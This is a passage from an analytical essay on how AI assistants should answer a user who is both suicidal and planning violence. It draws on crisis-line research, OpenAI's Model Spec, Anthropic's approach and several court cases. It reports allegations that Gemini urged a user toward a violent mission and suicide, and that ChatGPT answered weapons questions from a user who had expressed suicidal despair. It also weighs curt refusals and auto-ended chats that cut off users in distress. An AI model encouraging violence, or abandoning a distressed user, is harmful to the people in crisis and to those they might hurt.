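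Crisis lines come closer to what an assistant does, because a stranger responds to someone in despair and may never hear from him again. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) studied 1,085 suicidal callers to eight centers. Their intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell during the call. The researchers reached 380 of them again within a few weeks, and hopelessness and pain had fallen further. About 12% said, without being prompted, that the call had kept them from harming or killing themselves. The study had no comparison group, and people in an acute crisis often feel somewhat better an hour later even without help.

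*Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training on the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, a later study by Gould, Cross and colleagues (2013), helps with that problem. The researchers randomly decided when each of 17 centers would train its counselors in the method, then listened to calls from 1,410 suicidal people. Callers who reached a trained counselor seemed less depressed, less suicidal and more hopeful by the end of the call. Outcomes tended to be better when counselors did certain things, including exploring the caller's reasons for living and naming friends or relatives who could help.

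So what a counselor says seems to matter, not just that someone answered. PERF's question about what a person enjoys is close to asking about reasons for living, so that part of the police protocol has some indirect support. But the observers judged callers by how they sounded at the end of a call, and a caller who sounded better could still have died by suicide soon afterward.

Counselors can get similar responses in writing. In *Crisis text-line interventions*, Gould, Chowdhury and colleagues (2022) analyzed surveys from users of Crisis Text Line, an American service whose volunteers reply by text message. Nearly 90% of suicidal respondents found the conversation helpful, and almost half said it left them less suicidal. People who gave up on the conversation were probably less likely to fill in the survey, so the true shares may be lower.

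Follow-up contact has the oldest randomized evidence. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention*, Motto and Bostrom (2001) studied 843 people who had refused further treatment after a hospital stay for depression or suicidality. Roughly half received short letters several times a year that expressed concern and asked for nothing. Over the first two years, 1.8% of this group died by suicide, compared with 3.5% of those who received no letters. The gap later narrowed and was no longer statistically significant after five years.

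These patients had turned down help, as the worker might, and a few kind sentences still seemed to help some of them. Later studies have been less impressive. Milner, Carter and colleagues (2015) pooled trials of brief contact in *Letters, green cards, telephone calls and postcards* and found no significant reduction in the number of people who harmed themselves again or died by suicide, although those who did harm themselves did so less often.

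Text messages have had similarly mixed results. In *Effect of Augmenting Standard Care for Military Personnel With Brief Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention* (2019), Comtois, Kerbrat and colleagues randomly assigned 658 suicidal service members to usual care, with or without 11 caring texts over a year. The texts made no difference to the two main outcomes. On a secondary measure, 9% of those who got the texts attempted suicide, compared with 15% of the others. Because the main outcomes showed no benefit, this secondary result justifies another trial but little more.

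### The nearest online evidence

In all of these studies, a person wrote the messages or took the calls. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) instead ran one of the few randomized trials of an automatic response to people in crisis. Software on Koko, a peer-support app, identified users whose posts suggested a mental health crisis, and all of them received details of crisis services. A random group also got a short automated exchange, with questions about what might stop them from using those services and replies meant to address their concerns.

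Only 21.8% of the users said they were very likely to use the services. The most common reasons for reluctance were that they "just want to chat" or that their thoughts were too intense. Several hours later, people who had received the extra exchange reported using crisis services 23% more often than the control group. But only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up questions, and the trial did not measure whether the services helped them.

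This is the most useful result in the section for choosing among designs. It compares a bare referral with a referral plus a few responsive sentences, and the sentences seem to have helped. It also shows that a helpline number often isn't enough, because a man who just wants to chat has already found something to chat with.

Moonshot, a company that works against violent extremism, bought advertisements for mental health support and showed them to people who searched for violent extremist material. Moonshot reports that these people clicked on the ads more often than a comparison audience did. This suggests that some people drawn to violence are open to an offer of help. But most people who search for such material never attack anyone, and some are researchers, journalists or just curious. Nobody knows what happened to the people who clicked after they did so.

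A chatbot on the pornography site Pornhub combined a warning with an offer of help, much as a supportive refusal would. When users in Britain searched for child sexual abuse material, the site blocked the search, told them that the material was illegal and pointed them to a confidential helpline. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) found in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* that such searches declined over the roughly 18-month trial, and that most users who saw the warning didn't search for the material again in that session.

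Far fewer people accepted the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to roughly 68 calls or chats with the helpline, or about one for every 41,000 appearances. Many users may have typed an ambiguous term and not needed the service. Even so, discouraging a search with a warning is much easier than getting someone to talk to a counselor. The evaluation had no randomized control group, so other changes on the site could explain some of the decline.

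Online help can also do harm. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022) randomly offered 18,882 outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts usual care, extra care management or an online course in coping skills. Their *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training vs Usual Care on Self-harm Among Adult Outpatients With Suicidal Ideation* reports that care management made no significant difference, while the risk of self-harm was 29% higher among people offered the course than among those offered usual care. The researchers couldn't say why. Developers shouldn't assume that a short coping exercise in a chatbot's reply is harmless, although it differs from a course.

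*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 210 adults either used a therapy chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or were put on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more among those who used the chatbot. The trial excluded people who were actively suicidal, and staff monitored the conversations. Those precautions were responsible, but they make the result weak evidence about a case like the worker's.

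### How far this evidence is from the worker

The studies differ in how closely their subjects resemble the worker and how closely the contact resembles a chatbot's reply, and none is close in both respects.

| Evidence | Suicidal? | Threatening or planning violence? | Contact | Randomized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles mental health unit | Yes | Some | Human, face to face | No |
| ICAT training in Indianapolis | Some | Some | Human, face to face | Yes |
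| California gun-removal orders | Some | Yes | Courts and police | No |
| School survey on suicide | Some | Not studied | Written questions | Yes |
| Safety plans for veterans | Yes | Not studied | Human, face to face and phone | No |
| Training for crisis-line counselors | Yes | Not studied | Human, phone | Yes |
| Crisis Text Line | Yes | Not studied | Human, text | No |
| Caring texts to service members | Yes | Not studied | Human, text | Yes |
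| Koko prompt | Some | Not studied | Machine, text | Yes |
| Moonshot advertisements | Unknown | A few, perhaps | Online advertisement | No |
| Pornhub chatbot | Unknown | Not studied | Machine, text | No |

No published trial covers people who are both suicidal and planning to attack others, and one would be very hard to run. Suppose a supportive reply halved the worker's 1 in 12 chance of attacking. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, researchers would need about 1,050 men with the same level of risk, and would have to leave them all free to act. No ethics board would or should allow that.

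Researchers could instead measure outcomes short of an attack, such as whether a person agrees to talk to a counselor, gives his gun to someone else or says he feels less certain about dying. They could also test replies on people who are suicidal and angry but have no plan. The second premise has reasonable support for suicidal people in general, but until someone does such studies, applying it to the worker requires assuming that his grievance doesn't cancel the effect. Knoll's warning that such men may respond to empathy with contempt gives reason to doubt this.

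### Whether the methods need a human being

A negotiator might object that all of this depends on a person being there. Grubb treats a calm, soft voice as central to bringing emotions down, and cites an estimate that about 90% of the emotional information in speech comes from tone and body language. An assistant has neither, and the worker knows it can't worry about him. If the letters in Motto and Bostrom's trial worked because somebody cared enough to send them, the same words from a machine might do nothing.

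The point about voice is easier to answer. A figure like 90% can't hold for every message, because "I won't be alive next week" is alarming even in plain type. Crisis Text Line's volunteers also work without hearing or seeing the texter, and many texters say the volunteers help. Text still carries risks. Rassti (2014) noted that little research had examined negotiation by text message, and her own study compared only two transcripts, one spoken and one written.

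It is less clear whether it matters that a human wrote the words. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) tested this in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. People felt more heard after reading replies written by an AI than replies written by untrained humans, but they felt less heard if they believed the reply came from an AI. The worker knows he is talking to an AI, so the finding about the label applies to him. An assistant that hid this would break PERF's rule against lying, which exists because an officer caught in a lie may never regain the person's trust.

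The best reply to the negotiator is that a machine doesn't have to do the whole job. Thompson's *Police Add Texting To Crisis Negotiation Arsenal* describes a man in Kalamazoo, Michigan, who fled from police after a gas station robbery and held a gun to his head. He kept cutting short his phone calls with the negotiator, Andres Wells. About ten minutes after the last call, he texted Wells to ask him to call his girlfriend.

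Wells had never negotiated by text before. He told the Associated Press that the risk of misunderstanding and the lack of emotion outweighed the benefits, though he could show the messages to a relative or a colleague and ask for advice. Eventually he texted to ask whether he could call. The man agreed and surrendered 15 minutes later.

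## What AI assistants are instructed to do and what they have done

OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT include some of what crisis counselors do, telling the model to acknowledge a suicidal user's feelings, encourage him to contact someone he trusts, and stay on the subject. They also tell it to simply refuse when a user reveals that he means to do harm. Both instructions apply to the dismissed worker's message, so the reply he gets depends on how the model combines them.

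### Refusal and support in the Model Spec

In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI ranks each instruction. Nobody can override a "root" rule. A business that builds a product on the model can change lower-ranked rules, and in many cases the user can too. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can outweigh them.

OpenAI's ban on helping with crimes is a root rule. Once a user shows criminal intent, the model must withhold even information it would give anyone else, because OpenAI regards helping as an implicit endorsement. In one example, a user asks for a simple calculation and mentions that he is building a bomb. The approved reply declines in a single sentence. A reply that refuses to help with the bomb but then does the same calculation as a geometry problem violates the rule.

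OpenAI approves different replies for users who seem to be in trouble.

| What the user writes | Reply that OpenAI approves |
|---|---|
| Asks how to multiply a dangerous pathogen | One-line refusal |
| Asks for a calculation for a bomb he is building | One-line refusal |
| "I want to shoot someone", with no request | Suggests talking to someone he trusts or a professional, and offers to help |
| Has lost his job, can't pay rent, and asks where to buy something he could use to kill himself | Expresses concern, gives crisis resources and doesn't answer the question |
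| Thinks he might kill himself | Sympathy, a suggestion to contact someone he trusts, and crisis lines |
| Is thinking of joining a terrorist group | Facts about the group and the legal risks, then a suggestion to seek support |

The note that "a hard refusal is appropriate for malicious intent" appears beside the pathogen example. That user asks a technical question and expresses no feelings, so a one-line apology doesn't ignore anything he said. In the example of the man who wants to shoot someone, OpenAI marks the same kind of apology as having "minor issues" and prefers a reply that fits the context.

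The case of the man who has lost his job is the closest to the worker's. OpenAI expects the model to notice the danger in what looks like a shopping question, even though the man hasn't mentioned suicide. The worker has said outright that he won't be alive next week. If the worker hadn't mentioned the weapon and his former colleagues, there would be little doubt about which reply he should get.

OpenAI also lists three bad replies to the user who might kill himself: changing the subject, telling him there are many great things to live for, and giving him a helpline number with an explanation that the assistant isn't a therapist. OpenAI has therefore rejected something very close to the second design, refusal plus a helpline number, at least for a suicidal user who has asked for nothing dangerous.

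### Which instruction applies to the worker

None of these examples combines a threat to other people with a wish to die, so the answer has to come from the ranking. The duty to support someone at risk of suicide and the duty to refuse help with a crime are both root rules. They don't conflict, because the model can withhold everything the worker asked for and still respond to his despair. If they did conflict, the model should default to doing nothing, which in a conversation could mean saying almost nothing.

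The instruction to "simply refuse" when a user states illicit intent is only a guideline, and an exception to safe completion, the method OpenAI has preferred for its models since GPT-5. The root rule on crimes allows a model to add resources or alternatives to a refusal, as long as it doesn't shame the user. OpenAI ranks root rules above guidelines, so the worker should get a supportive refusal.

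It is much less certain that he would. A model learns largely from examples, and in the examples most like his request, the approved reply is one line long. The training policy that Yuan and colleagues describe also favors replies like that. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target, and the company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow it.

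A business can also override some of the supportive rules, including the instruction never to "change or quit the conversation" about mental health, which has only user rank. Suppose the worker's former employer runs a staff chatbot on the model and restricts it to questions about pay and benefits. The chatbot would still have to respond to a risk of suicide, but it might not have to keep talking to him afterward.

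The Spec gives less guidance on the worker's grievance. OpenAI wants the model to affirm a user's emotions without affirming "ungrounded" beliefs, and its example is a man who thinks newscasters are speaking directly to him. That approach would make sense for someone like the Binghamton gunman, who believed undercover police were persecuting him. But the worker's employer may have treated him unfairly, and the rule doesn't cover a true grievance that a man is using to justify killing people.

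OpenAI tells the model to de-escalate when a user is drawn to violent extremism, and to discourage him without lecturing. There is no equivalent rule for a man motivated only by being fired, which is strange because the typical pseudocommando has a personal grievance.

A more promising rule covers users who have an acceptable goal but ask for forbidden help with it. OpenAI's example is a man who wants to forge a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model declines, then offers to help him appeal the insurer's decision. Similarly, if the worker wants his back pay or a hearing as well as revenge, the assistant could offer to help with a wage claim, much as the negotiator does in Miller's example, but it shouldn't assume that back pay or a hearing is what he really wants.

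### Where the approved replies depart from the clinical evidence

OpenAI's approved replies to suicidal users, as published, do not include a question about whether the person is thinking of suicide. Clinicians have good evidence that asking does no harm, and it would help distinguish the worker from someone who is afraid of being killed.

Another of OpenAI's rules might discourage the assistant from asking the worker about suicide. The model must never ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse an ambiguous request. This protects ordinary users from interrogation and is reasonable for a question about chemistry or locks. But asking about suicide has a different purpose, because the assistant will refuse to help with the weapon whatever the worker answers. A model could easily miss that distinction unless OpenAI spells it out.

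In the approved replies, the assistant also tells suicidal users that people care deeply about them. This is probably true of most people, but the assistant can't know whether it is true of a particular user. To a friendless man like the Port Arthur gunman, the line could sound like proof that nobody is listening. OpenAI itself warns against "unrealistic reassurances", and PERF tells officers not to lie. Asking the worker who he would normally talk to carries less risk, because he can answer "nobody".

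The Spec's section on imminent harm tells the model to act when it notices danger, but the section's examples cover accidents and threats to the user, such as a gas leak or a stranger outside his home. In the example with the stranger, OpenAI labels the assistant's announcement that it is calling the police as overstepping.

Proofreading is a harder case. Many pseudocommandos write a final message, and one might ask an assistant to correct the grammar. OpenAI generally allows models to edit text that a user supplies, even text they would refuse to write, because the user already has the content. But this permission doesn't override the rules on crimes and self-harm. The assistant should respond to what the message means instead of correcting it, even though the user has asked for nothing dangerous.

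### Later rules at OpenAI and a different approach at Anthropic

OpenAI has changed the Spec several times since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a December 2025 update added principles for users aged 13 to 17. The model should refuse to take part in self-harm or violent role-play with them. When it sees a credible risk, it should put prevention first and encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult. These principles deal with violence and self-harm together and would suit many potential school shooters better than the adult rules do, but they don't cover the worker, who is too old.

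On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the whole Model Spec around five values, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice, with the most serious prohibitions unchanged. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The older examples on violence and self-harm have the same weakness, because each describes a user with a problem of violence or self-harm, but not both.

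OpenAI now wants its models to consider how a user might feel after thinking more carefully, and gives the example of someone who would regret sending an angry email. The model may raise such points but may not decide for the user. Crisis counselors do something similar when they ask an ambivalent caller about his reasons for living. The assistant could raise what the worker might regret and still refuse him the weapon, since that refusal doesn't depend on his changing his mind.

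OpenAI's public safety statements still treat violence and distress separately. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) has one paragraph on training models to refuse to provide instructions, tactics or planning that could enable violence. Another paragraph says that when users are in distress, the goal is also to de-escalate and guide them to real-world support. Only the second paragraph mentions de-escalation, although someone planning an attack may need it at least as much.

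According to the same statement, if trained reviewers conclude that a user has seriously broken the rules on violence, OpenAI aims to close his account immediately and stop him from opening another. The worker could therefore receive a kind answer and lose access to the assistant soon afterward. He might take that as another rejection after losing his job.

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, relies less on specific rules. Its constitution, published in January 2026, sets out the values the company wants Claude to have, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and to choose the reply that works best for all of them. It also requires Claude to point people to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if the business using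 the model has instructed otherwise.

Imagining everyone who might send the worker's message leads to much the same reply as the base rates did, one that withholds the dangerous help and responds to the despair. An assistant that reasons this way doesn't need an example that matches his case exactly. But outsiders can't read its judgments in advance as they can read a rule, so they have to test what Claude does.

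### The Florida State University case

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Police shot the suspect, a student, who survived. The released logs of his conversations with ChatGPT contain more than 13,000 messages. In them, he voiced grievances and, from March 2024 onward, made suicidal statements. On the day of the shooting, he asked ChatGPT about weapons, and it answered.

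This looks like the worker's message spread over 13 months. Under OpenAI's rule to assume good intentions, a model given only the last conversation might well answer. A better-worded refusal would have made no difference that day if nothing in that conversation gave the model a reason to refuse. OpenAI introduced safety summaries in 2026 to try to solve this problem.

Nobody has established that he wanted police to kill him, so calling the case suicide by cop would be a guess. A man can be suicidal for a year without intending to die in an attack, and being shot by police doesn't prove that he wanted to be. He reportedly asked ChatGPT what happens to school shooters in court, which suggests that he had at least considered surviving.

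Reese Gourley, who survived the FSU shooting, sued OpenAI in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Another woman, who has also sued, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. In response to her suit, OpenAI denied that it could have foreseen the attack or was legally obliged to alert anybody, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company later asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that chatbots aren't liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT isn't legally a product.

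The Model Spec contains a similar argument about factual information. Some information is harmless in one setting and useful to a criminal in another, and OpenAI calls such cases "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". That is fair when a user gives no sign of what he intends, but OpenAI also instructs models to refuse to provide the same information once he gives one. Much therefore depends on how clearly this user had revealed his intent, and on whether statements in earlier conversations should count.

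OpenAI's claim that it couldn't have predicted the attack is plausible, given how rare attackers are. But a suicidal statement calls for a response whether or not an attack will follow. A court could accept OpenAI's whole defense without deciding whether ChatGPT responded well to the user's despair.

The case is also a poor test of the current rules. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024, two months after the earliest suicidal statements. It released GPT-5, its first model trained for safe completions, only after the shooting. In October 2025, it updated one of its GPT-5 models to recognize distress better and de-escalate conversations. The logs show what an older system did over many months, but not whether different replies would have changed what he did.

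### Las Vegas and the Gavalas lawsuit

Two other cases combine a suicide with violence or alleged plans for it. On January 1, 2025, an American soldier shot himself in a truck just before it exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Several bystanders had minor injuries, and nobody else died. Police said he had used ChatGPT while preparing. Police did not kill him, so this wasn't suicide by cop, and he doesn't fit the definition of a pseudocommando because he murdered no one. The case is relevant mainly because it shows that someone can ask an assistant practical questions while intending to die.

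In the second case, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died by suicide in 2025, has sued Google over its assistant, Gemini. He alleges that Gemini drew his son into a delusion, urged him toward a violent mission near Miami's airport and later encouraged him to kill himself. Google has responded that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times.

Both accounts could be partly true, because an assistant can give a helpline number and then go back to reinforcing the belief that is endangering the user. If that happened, the problem lay in the rest of the conversation, and a test that credits a reply for containing a helpline number could miss it.

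### What advocates conclude from these cases

According to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *AI Report* (2026), Everytown for Gun Safety, an American group that campaigns against gun violence, argued in an autumn 2026 report that chatbots and other AI tools are making mass shootings worse. It cited the Florida State shooting and urged companies to improve their safeguards. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that it aided violent acts.

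Better safeguards would be worth having even if chatbots don't make shootings worse. One case can reveal a failure, but it can't show how often such failures happen or settle the broader question. Attackers found information long before chatbots existed, and as more people use AI, more attackers will have used it even if it has no effect on them. To show an effect, researchers would need to compare similar attacks with and without an assistant's help, or show that an assistant gave an attacker something he couldn't easily have found elsewhere.

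### Ending the conversation

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced stricter limits on what ChatGPT will tell anyone about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct attacks in detail or compare at length how much harm they did, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It will also share less information that could be misused when recent chats contain warning signs of violence. OpenAI planned to begin introducing the changes within weeks.

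The limits on discussing past attacks fit Mullen's proposal to take the glory out of these crimes. An assistant that won't rank massacres gives an admirer of earlier killers a little less to aspire to. Historians and worried parents will also get less detailed answers. They can find the facts elsewhere, but so can a determined attacker, which reduces the benefit of withholding them.

Another change is harder to reconcile with the clinical evidence. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). These measures go further than a hard refusal, which still lets the user write something else.

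There are good reasons to end some chats. A man who spends hours rehearsing his revenge may become more committed to it, and he gets more chances to draw out what the assistant has withheld. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI is working on these measures with experts in mental health and violence prevention.

These policies can conflict because the same person can be fixated on violence and want to die. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI told its models never to quit a conversation about mental health. If the worker writes about his former boss for an hour and then mentions that he won't be alive next week, that instruction favors continuing the chat, while the other policy favors ending it.

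In the worked example on detection, nine attack flags are correct and about 10,000 are false. If a fifth of the wrongly flagged users were suicidal, the same share as in the whole group, ending every flagged chat would cut off about 2,000 suicidal people along with the nine attackers, or more than 200 for each attacker. The true ratio could be higher, because despairing people may be more likely to write things that trigger a flag. Many of them would start another chat, but some might have been about to accept help.

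OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The report would be most useful if it included the share of ended chats in which the user had also expressed despair, and how many of those users then contacted a crisis service.

A company could meet much of the prosecutors' demand for stronger safeguards by ending more conversations, and it could easily count how many it had ended. Or it could keep the conversation open and have the assistant refuse to discuss weapons, targets or past attacks for the rest of the chat, however the worker rephrased his questions, but still answer if he wrote about wanting to die.

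## What a refusal should add for a despairing user

The fourth premise of the case for responding is that a reply to a suicidal man's despair neither weakens the assistant's refusal to discuss weapons nor adds harm. Whether this is true depends heavily on the reply's wording, so it is easiest to judge by looking at actual replies.

### Three replies to the worker

The dismissed worker has named the people he blames, written that he won't be alive next week, and asked for help with a weapon and a building. An assistant that only refuses might answer:

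> I'm sorry, but I can't help with that.

With a helpline number, the reply might be:

> I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. If you're thinking about suicide, you can call or text 988 at any hour.

A supportive refusal might read:

> I won't help with the weapon or the building. You also wrote that you won't be alive next week. Are you thinking about killing yourself? Losing your job sounds like a real blow, and you can tell me what happened, but I won't help you hurt anyone over it. Is there someone who could be with you tonight? You can also call or text 988 at any hour. If you'd rather not, what puts you off?

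All three replies withhold the same help, but they leave him different options. After the bare refusal, he can rephrase his request or leave. The helpline number gives him someone to call, but he has just said when he expects to be dead, so "if you're thinking about suicide" sounds as though nobody read his message. The supportive reply includes questions, and his answers could show whether he is suicidal, afraid or trying to shock.

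The supportive reply is also much longer, and an angry man may not finish it, which is a reason to put the refusal first and the question about suicide soon after. The assistant can wait until its next message to ask whether he is thinking of killing the people he named and whether he already has a weapon. Police trainers advise making one small request at a time, and a man who gets five questions at once may answer none. The drawback of waiting is that he may leave the conversation before the assistant asks about the killing or the weapon.

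Nobody has tested any of these replies on someone like him. Some parts of the supportive reply have much better support than others.

| Part of the reply | Best support | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing clearly, without accusing | Ratings of refusals, interviews with users | Some evidence about feelings, none about violence |
| Naming the despair | Negotiators' practice, crisis-line training | Indirect evidence |
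| Asking about suicide | Randomized survey in schools | Good evidence that asking does no harm |
| Asking about hurting others | Clinicians' practice | Judgment |
| Acknowledging the injury but not the revenge | A police psychologist's advice | Judgment |
| Suggesting distance from weapons | Israeli army's rifle policy | Good evidence on access, none on a chatbot's suggestion |
| Offering a person to talk to | Koko trial | Some direct evidence |
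| Keeping the conversation open | Caring letters and texts | Mixed evidence |
| Holding the refusal later on | Safety tests of models | Some evidence about models, judgment about people |

### Saying no without accusing him

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared five ways of answering a questionable request. In the study, 480 people in the United States each read eight neutral-sounding questions, such as a request for classic jokes, and imagined having a particular motive for asking. Half of the motives were malicious. They then rated the chatbot's replies, producing 3,840 sets of ratings.

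Flat refusals did worst. Giving a reason or suggesting a safer topic helped somewhat. People liked "partial compliance" best, which means giving a vague, general answer without disclosing that anything was left out. It cut negative reactions by more than half. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into wording refusals well and less into detecting what users intend.

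User preference is a poor guide for the worker's case, though, because people liked full compliance best, even when the motive they imagined was malicious. Partial compliance would also be a bad way to refuse him. He would get some general remarks about weapons, conclude that he needed a better question, and ask again. If he realized that the assistant was stalling, he would have good reason to doubt everything else it told him. One experienced chatbot user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed preferred hard refusals to soft ones because she could at least tell what was happening.

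The experiment also suggests that good wording can only help so much. Participants playing someone with a malicious motive reacted worse to a justified refusal than those playing someone with an innocent motive did to an unjustified one. This was only role-play, but a man who really wants a weapon will probably be angry however kindly the assistant refuses.

A curt reply is still worth avoiding. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways models refuse, cites an experiment by Wester and colleagues in which participants found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. Tang's interviews with six users and ten mental health professionals suggest why this might matter more for someone in distress. One user described hard refusals as "shaming and blaming", and a professional thought a hopeless person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help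 me."

Some of the users wanted the assistant to blame its own limits instead. One liked a companion app that apologized and said it was still learning to talk about the topic. An assistant can't honestly tell the worker that, because it is refusing on purpose. But it can avoid accusing him by saying "I won't help with the weapon or the building" rather than "I can't assist with planning a crime." This fits the police protocol's advice not to lecture, though neither that advice nor the interviews can show that a man who feels less accused is less likely to attack.

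### Naming the despair and asking about it

Negotiators name people's emotions as part of active listening. In one trial, callers to crisis lines did better when their counselors had special training, but the trial tested a whole course, so it can't show what naming feelings contributed. There is clearer evidence that users object when an assistant doesn't acknowledge their feelings. Ni and Yang cite users who felt they had to "fight with AI to get empathy" once a safety rule took effect.

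An assistant is safer repeating the worker's words than interpreting them. "You must feel hopeless" is a guess, and a man who feels humiliated may hear it as pity. The assistant could instead say "You wrote that you won't be alive next week", which can't be wrong because it only reports what he wrote. Repeating his words also keeps the tone flat, which is useful if he enjoys alarming people.

The direct question about suicide is the best-supported part of the reply. The New York school survey found no harm in asking it in writing, as an assistant would. If the worker says no or doesn't answer, the assistant would be no worse off than if it hadn't asked.

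That survey didn't test questions about violence, so whether to ask him if he is thinking of killing anyone else is a matter of judgment. Although the question could offend a man who never meant to hurt anybody, it follows naturally from what this man wrote, because he named the people he blames and then asked about a weapon. It would also be odd to ask only about his own death.

Clinicians go on to ask for details. One professional in Tang's study checks whether a suicidal client has a plan, an intention to act and the means to do it, and she becomes more concerned with each yes. Miller's *Suicide by cop* gives officers a similar list. An assistant should ask only some of these questions. Asking the worker to describe his plan for the building would invite him to rehearse the attack, and the assistant has no use for the details. It only needs to know whether he means to kill himself or anyone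 else, how soon, and whether he already has a weapon.

A more open question may reveal something the list would miss. Another professional, considering a user who had asked a chatbot where to find methamphetamine, would have asked what the person wanted from it. The reason might not be to get high. For example, a landlord might have offered to forgive the rent in exchange for the drug. The worker may also want something his request doesn't mention, and asking "What were you hoping would happen?" lets him say so.

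### Taking the injury seriously without taking his side

One user in Tang's study, angry about an argument online, felt "kind of betrayed" when a chatbot refused to help and thought it should have been on the user's side. The worker may also take any refusal as a sign that the assistant sides with his employer. A reply that ignores the firing would strengthen that impression.

Miller advises officers to work out what the main problem is, and distinguishes practical needs from a need to express something. In one of his examples, a man faces losing the car he needs to get to work. In another, a man wants his former wife to have to deal with the aftermath of his death. The worker could resemble either. An offer to help with a wage claim might get through to him if he needs his back pay, but if he wants his managers to be sorry, it may sound as though the assistant has missed the point.

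That is a reason to ask what happened before suggesting anything. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *ProSocialAlign*, draw the same lesson from motivational interviewing, a counseling method for people who are unsure about changing. People tend to resist being told how to fix their problems, but they start talking about change when someone works on a solution with them.

Warmth could strengthen the user's grievance, so any sympathetic sentence should be true whether or not the employer wronged him. The assistant can say "Losing your job sounds like a real blow." Because it has heard only one side, it should not say "They had no right to treat you like that" or tell him that the company must have had its reasons.

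This test is a matter of judgment, and a determined man could ignore the careful wording and hear only the sympathy. The men Dietz called collectors of injustice are good at finding support for their case. So the assistant should put the limit in the same sentence as the sympathy, as the sample reply does when it says it won't help him hurt anyone over the job. It should also avoid agreeing with each new complaint, and after the third it can ask what he wants to do about the first.

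Sympathy or a wage claim may not move a man who wants fame, because neither offers him that. Miller describes people who think suicide looks weak and who see being shot by police as a way to die like a warrior. Many suicidal people also imagine the remorse of those they leave behind.

Miller advises officers to commend a man who has surrendered for his courage in doing the right thing, so that he can see surrender as something other than defeat. An assistant could use this idea earlier by saying that it takes some strength to stop now. This might help, though it may well fail too. Even then, a supportive reply could benefit other men who send similar messages, and it gives a man seeking fame nothing more than a bare refusal would, provided the assistant stays calm and won't discuss how people would remember him.

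### Putting distance between him and a weapon

The Israeli army's rifle policy is strong evidence for keeping a suicidal person away from a gun. But an assistant can only suggest this, and there is no evidence on whether people follow such suggestions from a chatbot.

If the worker says he already has a gun, the assistant could ask whether he could spend the night somewhere else or have someone keep the gun for him. Leaving is probably the better suggestion because he can do it without picking up the gun. It also makes sense to ask only about tonight, because a night away from the gun is easier to agree to than giving it up for good, and the soldiers were separated from their rifles only for weekends.

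A man who is suspicious of the authorities might take the question as a first step toward confiscation. The assistant should ask in general terms about anything he might use, because a list of things to put away could give him ideas. The same question suits the depressed hunter, who is a danger mainly to himself and may not mind being asked if the assistant has been polite to him so far.

### Offering him a person to talk to

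Suicidal people often turn down a referral, and until recently nobody had tested how chatbots respond when they do. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

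In their first replies, all the chatbots recommended outside help, nearly always by naming a specific service, and 72.6% of those replies also asked about the user's safety. Most first replies to a suicidal user who asks for nothing dangerous therefore already do more than refer the user to help.

The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations. The persistent chatbots didn't always ask about the user's safety. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked in only 0.7% of its replies, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which was nearly as persistent, asked in 90.7%.

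Of 8,818 replies urging outside help, only 173 (2%) asked what kept the user from seeking it. This omission is striking because, in the Koko trial, a short automated exchange about that reluctance seemed to make people more likely to use crisis services. The sample reply ends by asking the worker what puts him off seeking help because more direct evidence supports asking that question than giving the phone number.

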